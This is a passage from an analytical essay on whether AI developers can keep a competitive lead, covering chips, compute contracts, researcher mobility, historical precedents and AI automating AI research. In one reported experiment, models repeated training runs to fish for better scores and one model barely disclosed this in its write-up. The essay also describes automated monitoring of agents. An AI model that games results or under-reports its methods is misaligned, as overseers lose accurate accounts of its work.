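Either arithmetic or memory bandwidth can limit a chip's speed, and a well-matched model uses both fully. An imaginary chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory can do 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A model answering one user does about two operations for each one-byte weight it reads, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. If the model answers 125 users at once, it uses each weight it reads for all of them, and the chip is fully busy. Designers can also improve the match by changing the number and width of a model's layers, or by asking the chip maker for more bandwidth and less arithmetic.

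Frontier firms publish little about how much they gain from this. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) gives a figure for much smaller models, built to run on devices with limited power and memory. A model designed for the device had 19.42% lower perplexity than a standard, general-purpose small model that ran equally fast. That is a sizeable gain, but frontier developers already fit their models to their chips, so a leader gains only to the extent that its fit is better than its rivals'.

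Secrecy could make co-design more valuable. A new chip takes years to design and manufacture, and designers have to guess what models will look like when it arrives. A firm with an unpublished kind of model would know what chip to order before anyone else. But it would have to tell its partners enough to build the chip, and those partners also work for its competitors.

### Cheaper computing, in months

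Better hardware can help a firm by lowering its costs, securing its supply or letting it deny supply to others. These advantages differ greatly in value, though people often treat them as the same.

For an illustration of the effect on costs, suppose a firm's own chips make its computing 30% cheaper than a rival's. The same budget then buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing 5-fold a year. At that rate it grows by a factor of 1.43 in

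ln(1.43) ÷ ln(5) = 0.22 years,

or about 2.7 months. A rival with the same budget could train an equally large model 2.7 months later. The delay stays at 2.7 months for as long as the discount stays at 30%, so this is a fixed clock-time lead of the kind Kokotajlo ended up with.

The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has been rising by 14 points a year. If larger training runs caused all of that rise, 2.7 months would be worth about 3 points. They cause only part of it, so the real figure is lower.

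A rival can also offset the advantage by spending more. If the leader spends $50 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026, a rival without the discount needs about $71 billion to buy as much. Google might manage an extra $21 billion a year, but most start-ups could not.

The discount would equal more months of growth if training compute grew more slowly. Training compute has grown so fast partly because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects this source of growth to run out within a few years, after which the developers' growth would depend more on how fast the industry makes chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, a 30% discount would equal 4.7 months of growth.

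A company that rents its chips to competitors gives away part of its cost advantage. When Anthropic runs a model on a TPU, it uses the same efficient hardware as Google, though it also pays whatever margin Google adds to the price. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Google has begun selling TPUs outright to an outside customer. Google evidently expects to earn more from selling its chips than from being the only firm to use them.

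### Assured capacity when chips are scarce

Anthropic ran short of compute in the third quarter of 2026 and bought $5.0 billion of it on short-term contracts, about half its computing bill. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company told investors this compute "costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. Computing took 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

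Anthropic also could not serve everyone who wanted to use its model, which was the top-ranked public model in November. In a survey from that month that the analyst Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

Epoch estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so money can't fix a shortage quickly. A firm with a technical lead of a few months but no spare chips may spend those months waiting, while a rival with a slightly worse model can immediately use capacity it reserved two years ago. I expect assured supply to be worth more than a 30% discount in most shortages, though no published estimate gives its value in months of technical lead.

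Reserving capacity is risky, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its total from a filing of 10 November. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained that too little capacity sends customers to competitors and too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said it plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its range of forecasts. That caution may partly explain why its customers keep hitting limits.

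### Suppliers that are also competitors

Foreclosure would be the most powerful of these advantages, because a rival with no chips cannot train anything, while a discount only delays a rival. The leading developers look exposed to it because, as Epoch AI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic's main suppliers all build AI models of their own. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the supply terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Forlini and Cape Fear Advisors give those for SpaceX.

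| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaks the contract, or cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver |
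| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from how it uses their machines. The SpaceX contracts carry the most obvious risk. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops competing models, and it could take back its capacity in 90 days, but a replacement data centre would take two years.

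It would be expensive. SpaceX earned about $5.0 billion, a third of its third-quarter revenue, from a single customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors assumes Anthropic would give up the SpaceX capacity first. At full delivery, that capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month, more than the monthly average for any other supplier Anthropic names. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with long-term capacity as the latter arrives.

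The same arithmetic usually protects most developers. A cloud company might make $5 billion a year in profit from renting chips to a rival with $20 billion in sales. If it cut the rival off and a fifth of those sales moved to its own model at a 50% profit margin, it would gain $2 billion and lose $5 billion. It could rent the chips to someone else, but the rival could also find another supplier, as OpenAI did when it stopped relying on Microsoft alone.

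Cutting off a rival's chips would be more profitable for a cloud company whose own model is far ahead of everyone else's. Most of the rival's customers would then switch to that model, and the freed chips would be worth more to the company for its own use than as rentals. Foreclosure is therefore more likely to follow a large technical lead than to create one. It would also be more likely in a severe shortage, when the rival could not find chips elsewhere. Today a rival usually could, since more than half of the world's AI compute is probably outside the leading developers.

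Suppliers can also apply pressure in gentler ways. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Broadcom is lending Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on chips, according to Rijo (*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). Interest on the loan is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, and at 9% a debt doubles in about eight years. Anthropic also depends on cloud companies to reach customers. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026).

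Anthropic is trying to escape this dependence by leasing chips in dedicated data centres, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. But it then depends on its partners instead. About $214 billion of its commitments can still fall through, for example if a partner fails to get financing or permission to build. Patience writes that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing its site.

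A firm that designs its own chips still depends on others to make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all compete for capacity at the same few chip and memory factories, and even a developer with a better chip has to secure enough of that capacity to build it in quantity.

### IBM's System/360

Before 1964, IBM sold several families of computers that could not run each other's programs. A company that outgrew its small machine had to buy a bigger one and rewrite its software. In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a range of computers that all used the same instructions, so a payroll program written for a cheap model would run on an expensive one. IBM is usually said to have spent about $5 billion on the project, more than its yearly revenue at the time.

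IBM offered a range of machines that let customers move to larger models as their needs grew, backed by the largest sales and service force in the business. The machines were not technically the best available, and Control Data, a much smaller company, made the fastest computer of 1964.

The lock-in grew as customers used their computers, because they wrote more programs that they would have to convert if they switched. Suppose a firm paid IBM $1 million a year for its computer, and a competitor offered an equally good one for $800,000 a year. If converting the firm's programs cost $1 million, the switch would take five years to pay off, and by then both machines would be out of date. IBM could therefore charge quite a large premium without losing such a customer.

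In 1963 Honeywell brought out a computer with a program called Liberator, which converted software written for a popular older IBM machine. The computer sold well enough to make IBM hurry System/360 to market. RCA instead built computers that could run most System/360 programs. It gave up in 1971 after heavy losses, which suggests that customers stayed with IBM for other reasons besides software.

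Other companies did better by copying one part at a time. Because every System/360 connected to its disks and tape drives the same way, firms such as Telex and Memorex could make cheaper equipment that plugged into an IBM computer. IBM responded by cutting prices, offering long leases and moving some of the connecting electronics inside the computer, where outsiders could not replace them. Telex sued and won in 1973, then lost on appeal two years later.

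The boldest copier was Gene Amdahl, one of System/360's chief designers. He left IBM in 1970, and by 1975, with money from Fujitsu, he was selling a complete computer that ran IBM's software. Hitachi soon made compatible machines too. The Next Platform credits their survival to antitrust authorities that made IBM let its software run on competitors' machines. That account is somewhat simplified, because the US case ended without any such order. The clearest commitment came in 1984, when IBM promised the European Commission that it would give competitors technical details of its interfaces.

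IBM had also changed how it charged for software. Until 1969, the price of a computer included programs, training and help from IBM's engineers, so independent software companies had to compete with something that looked free. That June, IBM announced it would charge for most of these separately. It was under legal pressure and its software costs were climbing, and historians still argue about which mattered more. An independent software industry grew quickly afterwards. Much of what it sold ran on IBM machines, so the change gave customers more choice of software and, if anything, another reason to keep IBM's hardware.

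The US Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. The trial did not start until 1975. In January 1982 the government dropped the case, calling it "without merit". The litigation may have made IBM more careful with competitors, but the court never ordered it to do anything.

### What eroded IBM's position

IBM lost its hold on computing mainly because people began to use computers that were not mainframes. In 1965 Digital Equipment Corporation released a small computer for $18,000, a fraction of the price of a typical System/360. Laboratories and factories that had never owned a mainframe bought small machines for new jobs, so they had no old programs to convert. Microprocessors then made desktop computers affordable. IBM released its PC in 1981 and led that market for a while too, but it had bought the processor from Intel and the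 operating system from Microsoft, and both companies were free to sell to other computer makers. By the early 1990s, networks of small machines were doing much of the work that companies used to run on mainframes, and IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993.

The lock-in never really ended. IBM still sells mainframes that can run programs written for System/360, and banks and airlines found it too expensive or too risky to leave. IBM kept those customers but missed most of the growth, because the lock-in applied only to programs that already existed.

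The Next Platform expects the same to happen to Nvidia because, it argues, newer and cheaper platforms always undercut older ones. "Always" is too strong, and the process could take a quarter of a century. Nvidia is still the closest parallel to IBM in AI. It sells successive generations of compatible chips, its customers have built up years of CUDA software, and competitors are writing conversion tools much as Honeywell did.

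But Nvidia's lock-in does not give any one AI developer a lead, because Nvidia sells to nearly all of them. Its customers are also in a much better position than IBM's were. IBM had thousands of customers, few of which could have designed a computer. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Google, Amazon and Meta already design chips. And if an agent can convert a small project for ten dollars, the cost of leaving Nvidia is falling as it never did for IBM's customers.

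AI developers are in almost the opposite position from IBM. IBM's customers were stuck, and they paid it rent year after year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's own bills, however, are fixed for years by long contracts. A company that has connected its software to Claude can try GPT or Gemini with fairly small changes. It may have to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests, but it does not have to rebuild systems such as payroll.

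Google comes closest to owning everything IBM owned. It designs its own chips, runs the data centres, trains the model and reaches billions of people through its own products. It has used TPUs in its data centres since 2015, before Anthropic or OpenAI sold models. Yet in October 2026 its best model ranked behind those of two companies that rent nearly all their chips, including one that rented TPUs from Google. This suggests that hardware built for one platform is not enough to produce a lasting lead.

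## Skilled people, AI that does their work, and the precedent of British textile machinery

Google has lost researchers despite its hardware. Within three days in June 2026, John Jumper left for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, according to IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and Shazeer is one of the inventors of the transformer.

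The fourth premise is about people as well as hardware. If a lead depends on what researchers know, rivals can catch up by hiring them. But a firm whose own AI did most of the research would have far fewer researchers for rivals to hire.

### What a few hundred people know

Chinese researchers call the choices behind a model its "recipe", as the technology outlet 智能涌现 explains in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. The recipe covers the size of the model, the mix of data, the training route and many small tricks. A published paper describes the version that worked, but someone who worked on the model also knows about the many failed attempts, and can often tell from the first days of a training run that something is wrong.

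Few people have had the chance to learn this, because only a few firms have enough chips to practise on. A headhunter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training project. That figure may be low, since headhunters profit when talent seems scarce, but the list ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used when it began recruiting core researchers in earnest in 2024 was not much longer, at a few hundred names.

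These people are valuable largely because they help decide which experiments to run. According to 智能涌现, the computing for one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million). Suppose a laboratory runs 20 large experiments a year at $50 million each, and one in five leads to a useful improvement. It gets four improvements for $1 billion, or $250 million each. If a better research lead raises the success rate to one in four, the same budget gives five improvements, so that person's judgement is worth $250 million a year to the laboratory.

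### Where AI staff go

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) mapped the movement of AI staff between companies from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. It covered listed companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. A job counted as an AI job if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. The study counted a move each time someone left an AI job at one company for a job at another in the same region.

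To find the companies at the centre of this network, they used PageRank, a measure that Google first developed for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it hires from other companies that score highly:

score of company i = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × the sum, over every other company j, of (score of j × share of j's departing AI staff who join i)

N is the number of companies. If a fifth of the AI staff who leave a company with a score of 0.10 go to one rival, that adds 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.017 to the rival's score.

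The table compares AI staff with everyone else. The "core" is the tenth of companies with the highest PageRank.

| | AI staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hires going to the top tenth of hiring firms, 2010 | 55.8% | about 83% |
| The same share, 2022 | 73.0% | about 83% |
| Core companies still in the core a year later, United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Core companies still in the core a year later, Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
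| Core companies still in the core a year later, Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

AI hiring became much more concentrated, though in 2022 it was still less concentrated than other hiring. In the United States, a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another attracted about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other staff.

But companies did not stay at the centre for long. If 72.6% of the American core remains each year, about 20% will have stayed in it for all five years of a five-year period, compared with about 61% for other staff. This resembles the market for AI models, where a few firms hold most of the capability and keep overtaking one another.

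Li and colleagues also found that companies that moved sharply towards the centre were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that had not. They caution that better prospects may attract both staff and investors, in which case the hiring would not have caused the gain.

The study provides little direct evidence about frontier researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, and the ten most central American firms included Walmart and General Motors, whose AI staff mostly do other kinds of work. The data also end before the generative AI boom.

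More recent counts suggest that frontier researchers move at least as much. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), an article on AI pay from the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites figures from the data provider People in AI. Over a year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785. Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%, and its researchers' median tenure was 0.8 years.

Rapid hiring can produce that short tenure without anyone quitting, since at least 60% of a team that grows by 150% in a year must be new. But the short tenure does mean that most of Anthropic's researchers recently worked somewhere else and brought what they had learned there. OpenAI is one likely source, since IT168 cites an estimate by the data firm SignalFire that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round.

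### Pay, and hiring a team without buying the company

In mid-2025, while Meta was setting up a new laboratory, it reportedly offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI said so publicly. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said the offers were real, and called them fairly cheap for the value a researcher could create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Meta did offer large sums, but nobody has shown that it paid a signing bonus of that size.

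Huxiu argues that employers price a researcher by how much they would lose if a competitor hired that person. The premium comes from the researcher's position, and it would shift if progress came to depend on a different kind of skill. Salaries are also small next to spending on hardware. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that the top pay packages in China have reached 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. Tencent's capital spending in a single quarter, 52.8 billion yuan, would pay for about 2,600 of them.

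A firm with enough money can hire a rival's staff and gain its methods with them. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, within a year, and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. One now heads Tencent's multimodal team, which works on models that handle images and video as well as text. 智能涌现 reports that ByteDance had earlier, in late 2024, hired Zhou Chang from Alibaba, where he had led multimodal pre-training, and that his work became the basis of ByteDance's successful video model, Seedance. Methods can also leak before anyone changes jobs, because some candidates describe their team's methods in interviews.

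A large company can also hire most of a start-up's research team at once. It typically pays to license the start-up's technology and offers jobs to the founders and the best researchers. The start-up uses much of the money to pay its investors, and the remaining business carries on under new management. The table lists four such deals, with the prices that news organisations reported.

| Date | Buyer and start-up | Reported price | Who moved |
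|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection AI | About $650 million | Two co-founders and most of the staff |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | About $2.7 billion | Two co-founders and some researchers |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | About $14.3 billion, including 49% of the company | The chief executive and several others |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | About $2.4 billion | Two co-founders and some researchers |

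These deals are quicker than takeovers and may avoid a formal merger review, though regulators have begun to examine them. They can also leave ordinary employees with stock options in a company whose best people have left.

Even a very expensive deal may not keep people for long. Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, and a main purpose of the 2024 deal was to bring him back. He helped lead the work on Gemini, then left for OpenAI after 22 months. Start-ups also struggle to keep people. Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, announced on 27 July that she was leaving because of exhaustion. Two days later, she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead its research on AI that improves itself.

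### Why firms cannot make people stay

Many employers outside California use non-compete clauses, which bar staff from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving. A California law from 1872 voids nearly all of these clauses. The state's supreme court confirmed in 2008 that even narrow restrictions on employees are void, and since January 2024 state law has also covered contracts signed elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so a researcher there can usually move from one to another without a waiting period.

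At Google DeepMind's London offices, where English law allows reasonable non-competes, some staff reportedly had to wait up to a year, on full pay, before joining a rival. If an AI firm is four months ahead, a researcher who leaves it and has to wait twelve months will bring competitors methods they have probably already found.

California's ban on non-compete agreements has an exception for owners who sell a business. A company that buys a start-up outright can therefore bind the start-up's founders not to compete, but one that only licenses the technology and hires the team may not have that protection.

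Firms in California can still sue over stolen trade secrets, and that works best against people who take files. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in 2016 and soon went to work for Uber. Uber later gave Google's sister company Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle the case, and Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Cases over what someone remembers are much harder to win. The law protects memorised secrets too, but a person's general skill is their own, and a court can seldom tell which of the two led a researcher to choose a particular mix of data. Californian courts also refuse to stop people from taking a job just because they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets.

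So firms mostly rely on incentives, such as shares that staff receive over several years. Some also limit how many people know the whole method, though this slows their own research. A shared mission can keep people too, but 新智元 reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned colleagues that more and more recruits are joining for the money.

### British textile machinery

In the eighteenth century, Britain tried to keep a technical lead by forbidding skilled people to leave. It first outlawed recruiting artisans for work abroad in 1719. From 1750, a recruiter faced a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker, and artisans who ignored an order to come home could lose their property in Britain. Parliament banned the export of cotton-making tools in 1774 and extended the ban to models and plans in 1781.

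The most valuable secret was Richard Arkwright's system for spinning cotton by water power, which he put to work at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. His spinning frame passed the cotton between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before, which drew the fibres out into a thin strand. The rollers tore the cotton if the pairs were closer together than the length of the fibres, and made lumpy thread if they were too far apart. The right distance depended on the cotton, so a worker had to know how to adjust the machine as well as build it.

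Samuel Slater learned this during more than six years as an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, one of Arkwright's partners. In 1789 he sailed for New York, by most accounts pretending to be a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines modelled on British ones, but nobody could get them to run well. Slater decided they were useless as they stood. He built new machinery with local carpenters and ironworkers, and the mill at Pawtucket started in December 1790, about eleven months after he arrived.

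Even Slater struggled at first with the carding machine, which combs raw cotton before spinning. The cotton rolled up into lumps instead of coming off evenly. As the story is usually told, Slater traced the fault to the angle of the wire teeth and bent them by hand until the machine worked. Even with a drawing that showed the teeth, someone who had never seen a carding machine fail would have had trouble guessing which of its hundreds of parts was causing the problem.

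In Germany, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had opened a water-powered mill near Düsseldorf in about 1784, using machinery and know-how from England, and named the place Cromford. Arkwright's system therefore took about 13 years to reach Germany and 19 to reach the United States. The power loom, which Edmund Cartwright patented in 1785, took longer to cross the Atlantic. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills between 1810 and 1812 and memorised what he could of their power looms. By 1814 he and the mechanic Paul Moody had a working loom in Massachusetts, when Britain had only a few thousand power looms.

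Britain let artisans emigrate freely from 1824, after a parliamentary committee heard how easily they got round the law against it. It still banned the export of much machinery until 1843, although the government granted many licences from 1825. The remaining ban gave foreigners who couldn't buy British machines more reason to hire British mechanics to build them. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, had already started making wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium in about 1799, and his family's works became one of the largest engineering firms in Europe.

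Britain's commercial lead lasted far longer than its secrets. In 1913, more than a century after Slater's mill opened, its exports of cotton cloth peaked and it still had about two-fifths of the world's cotton spindles. By then, anyone could buy the machines. Lancashire's advantages were experienced workers, nearby machine makers, and merchants with customers worldwide. In Teece's terms, Britain had used the years of secrecy to build complementary assets.

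An AI developer would probably have much less time. Slater crossed an ocean to a place with no modern mill, and he had to train everyone he worked with. A researcher who moves between AI developers in San Francisco joins a team that already does similar work on similar chips, and may only have to tell the team which of two approaches worked better.

### How much research AI can already do

British mill owners could not use their cotton to do the work of artisans, but AI developers sell a product that does some of the work of the people who make it. According to the security filing that Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) summarises, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

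The amount of code is a poor measure of research, since a program with ten times as many lines may do nothing more. Anthropic has also tried to measure the research itself. It sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 into 378 detailed categories. One instance of Claude investigated how staff did the work in each category, and another rated how much of it AI did, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

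IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports an estimate that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely by itself. The ratings may be too generous or too harsh, since they come from the company's own model, but small rating errors can't explain such a large rise in six months.

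Outside tests suggest that the missing part is judgement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model learn from its own mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

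On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running times, and excluding gains from bending the rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. A laboratory that used such results would need people to check all of them.

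The human method was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the test, but neither model matched it. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 stopped trying to implement it after several bad results. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested longer projects in a study first released in July. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that were still unpublished, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus time on graphics processors. The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded both of its papers as clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

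The agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. It tested promising ideas on tiny datasets, took the weak results as proof that the ideas were wrong, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, it added caveats instead of running a better experiment. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost all the same faults. The study is small, with only two questions, and its graders knew that a machine had written the papers. But the abilities the agent failed to show are the ones that make human researchers so expensive.

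AI does far better when a score shows whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of a smaller model. Public benchmarks measured each fault, and one attempt took about half an hour on a single chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

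The Riemann proof fits the same pattern, because a mathematician or a computer can check a proof. But the hardest choices in AI research often can't be tested quickly. A team may have to spend $50 million to find out whether a new architecture will work at full scale.

None of these tests covered the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or the stronger models that the two companies have not released. In its amended filing, Anthropic says it expects future models to bring what it calls dramatically accelerated progress, perhaps imminently. It also says it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive models safely without meaningful human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets automated AI research as the company's core business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it does not automate this research.

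### A developer with very few researchers

Suppose a firm reaches the point where 20 people with a large AI workforce can do what 500 researchers do now. Fewer people could then take its secrets to a competitor. If 15% of research staff leave for rivals each year, a firm with 500 loses 75 people and a firm with 20 loses three. Even so, if each person decides independently, there is only about a 4% chance that all 20 stay through a given year. With five people, the chance is 44%. Each person on such a small team would also know much more about the firm's methods than a typical researcher does today.

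Automation would make secrets easier to steal in another way. Slater carried his knowledge in his head, where a customs officer searching his luggage could not have found it. An AI that does research has its skill stored in its weights and its working notes in log files. A thief who copied both would have the research staff and a record of everything they had tried, including the failures that people seldom write down. The firm could worry less about resignations but would have to worry much more about computer security.

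A firm that sells access to its best model also sells some of this skill to its competitors. Unless the firm limits what customers can do, a rival can pay to use the same model for its own AI research.

Having fewer employees would also weaken an important check on the people in charge. In 2018, thousands of Google staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, about a dozen resigned, and the company let the contract lapse. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Staff therefore don't always restrain a chief executive, and at OpenAI they overruled the board that was supposed to. But at both companies the people in charge had to give way because they could not run the business without their staff, whereas a firm whose AI did the work could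 have let the staff go.

Outsiders also rely on employees to find out what a firm is doing. Mills's account of the hidden models relied on more than two dozen sources. A firm with 20 researchers might not have one person willing to talk, and anyone who did would run a much greater risk of being identified.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of employee shares that carries votes on limited matters. A trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders would need to persuade far fewer people if the company had far fewer employees.

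Much of the supervision of AI agents is already automatic. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination and passes roughly the 50 most serious to people. This may be the only practical way to watch so many agents, but it makes human judgement of their behaviour depend on whether the software selects the right transcripts.

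In principle, AI could strengthen these checks. A firm could assign thousands of agents to audit its decisions and report misconduct to the board or a regulator. But management would control what the agents looked for and whom they told, unless someone outside the firm did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as the company's own risk teams have. These evaluators would help, but they could not stop work by resigning.

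Some leaders might cut staff without wanting more power. AI labour is much cheaper, and if people slow the work down, a firm that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points to the same pressure, because the first company to automate stands to gain so much. A firm with few staff would also be easier for others to control. A government that seized an AI developer today would need hundreds of researchers to cooperate, but an automated developer might keep running under new management.

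### From people to compute

Once AI does the research, the number of chips becomes the main limit. Chips run the AI researchers and also the experiments those researchers want to try. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that

research output = √(labour × compute)

If AI gives a firm 100 times as much research labour and its compute stays the same, its research output rises tenfold. If a competitor with twice as much compute for experiments then automates too, it produces about 1.4 (√2) times as much research as the first firm. The first firm's talented people no longer make up for its smaller supply of chips.

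The formula assumes that more thinking can partly replace experiments. If every useful idea instead needs a test run of a fixed size, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are in full use. How far thinking can replace experiments probably depends on the research question. Chen and colleagues' agents could try ideas in half an hour on one chip, but ideas that help only in large models need large tests.

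This shift would favour companies like Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but keeps losing researchers. It would hurt a firm that leads because of its people and rents its chips. A private lead in automated research could therefore help its owner most in the months before rivals automate too.

### Why the remaining staff may become more valuable

Automation can also make each remaining employee more important for a while. Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a project, 80 writing code and 20 choosing the experiment and checking the results. If AI cuts the coding to 4 hours, the project takes 24, and she can finish about four projects in the time one used to take. If she leaves, the firm loses about four times as much research as before, and a rival that hires her gains correspondingly more. She can therefore demand more pay, and her objections carry more weight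 with management.

Hiring in 2026 is consistent with this. Anthropic reports that AI writes nearly all its code, yet it has been adding researchers very quickly. In the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, the models could do the engineering but chose and judged experiments badly. This suggests that the same skill, good human judgement, is scarce, and it becomes more valuable when AI can do the engineering.

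The textile industry went through something similar. Spinning machines produced so much cheap yarn that Britain needed many more people to weave it by hand, and in the 1790s handloom weavers earned unusually good wages. Their number kept rising until the 1820s, when it reached about 240,000. By then their pay had fallen steeply, partly because the trade was easy to learn and many newcomers had entered it. Power looms then took over the work, and handloom weaving of cotton almost disappeared within a few decades.

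AI researchers are better protected from newcomers than the weavers were, because experience with large training runs is hard to get, but they may have less time before machines can do the rest of their job. Mechanised weaving became common about half a century after mechanised spinning, while the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

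## Selling a lead or keeping it for the firm's own use, and the precedent of the Medallion fund

The fifth premise is that a firm can convert its lead into power over prices and customers, and then into wider power. How much the lead earns depends largely on how the firm uses its best model. It can sell access to everyone, sell only to chosen customers, sell finished products made with the model, or keep the model to itself and use it to run businesses in other industries.

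### Four ways to use the best model

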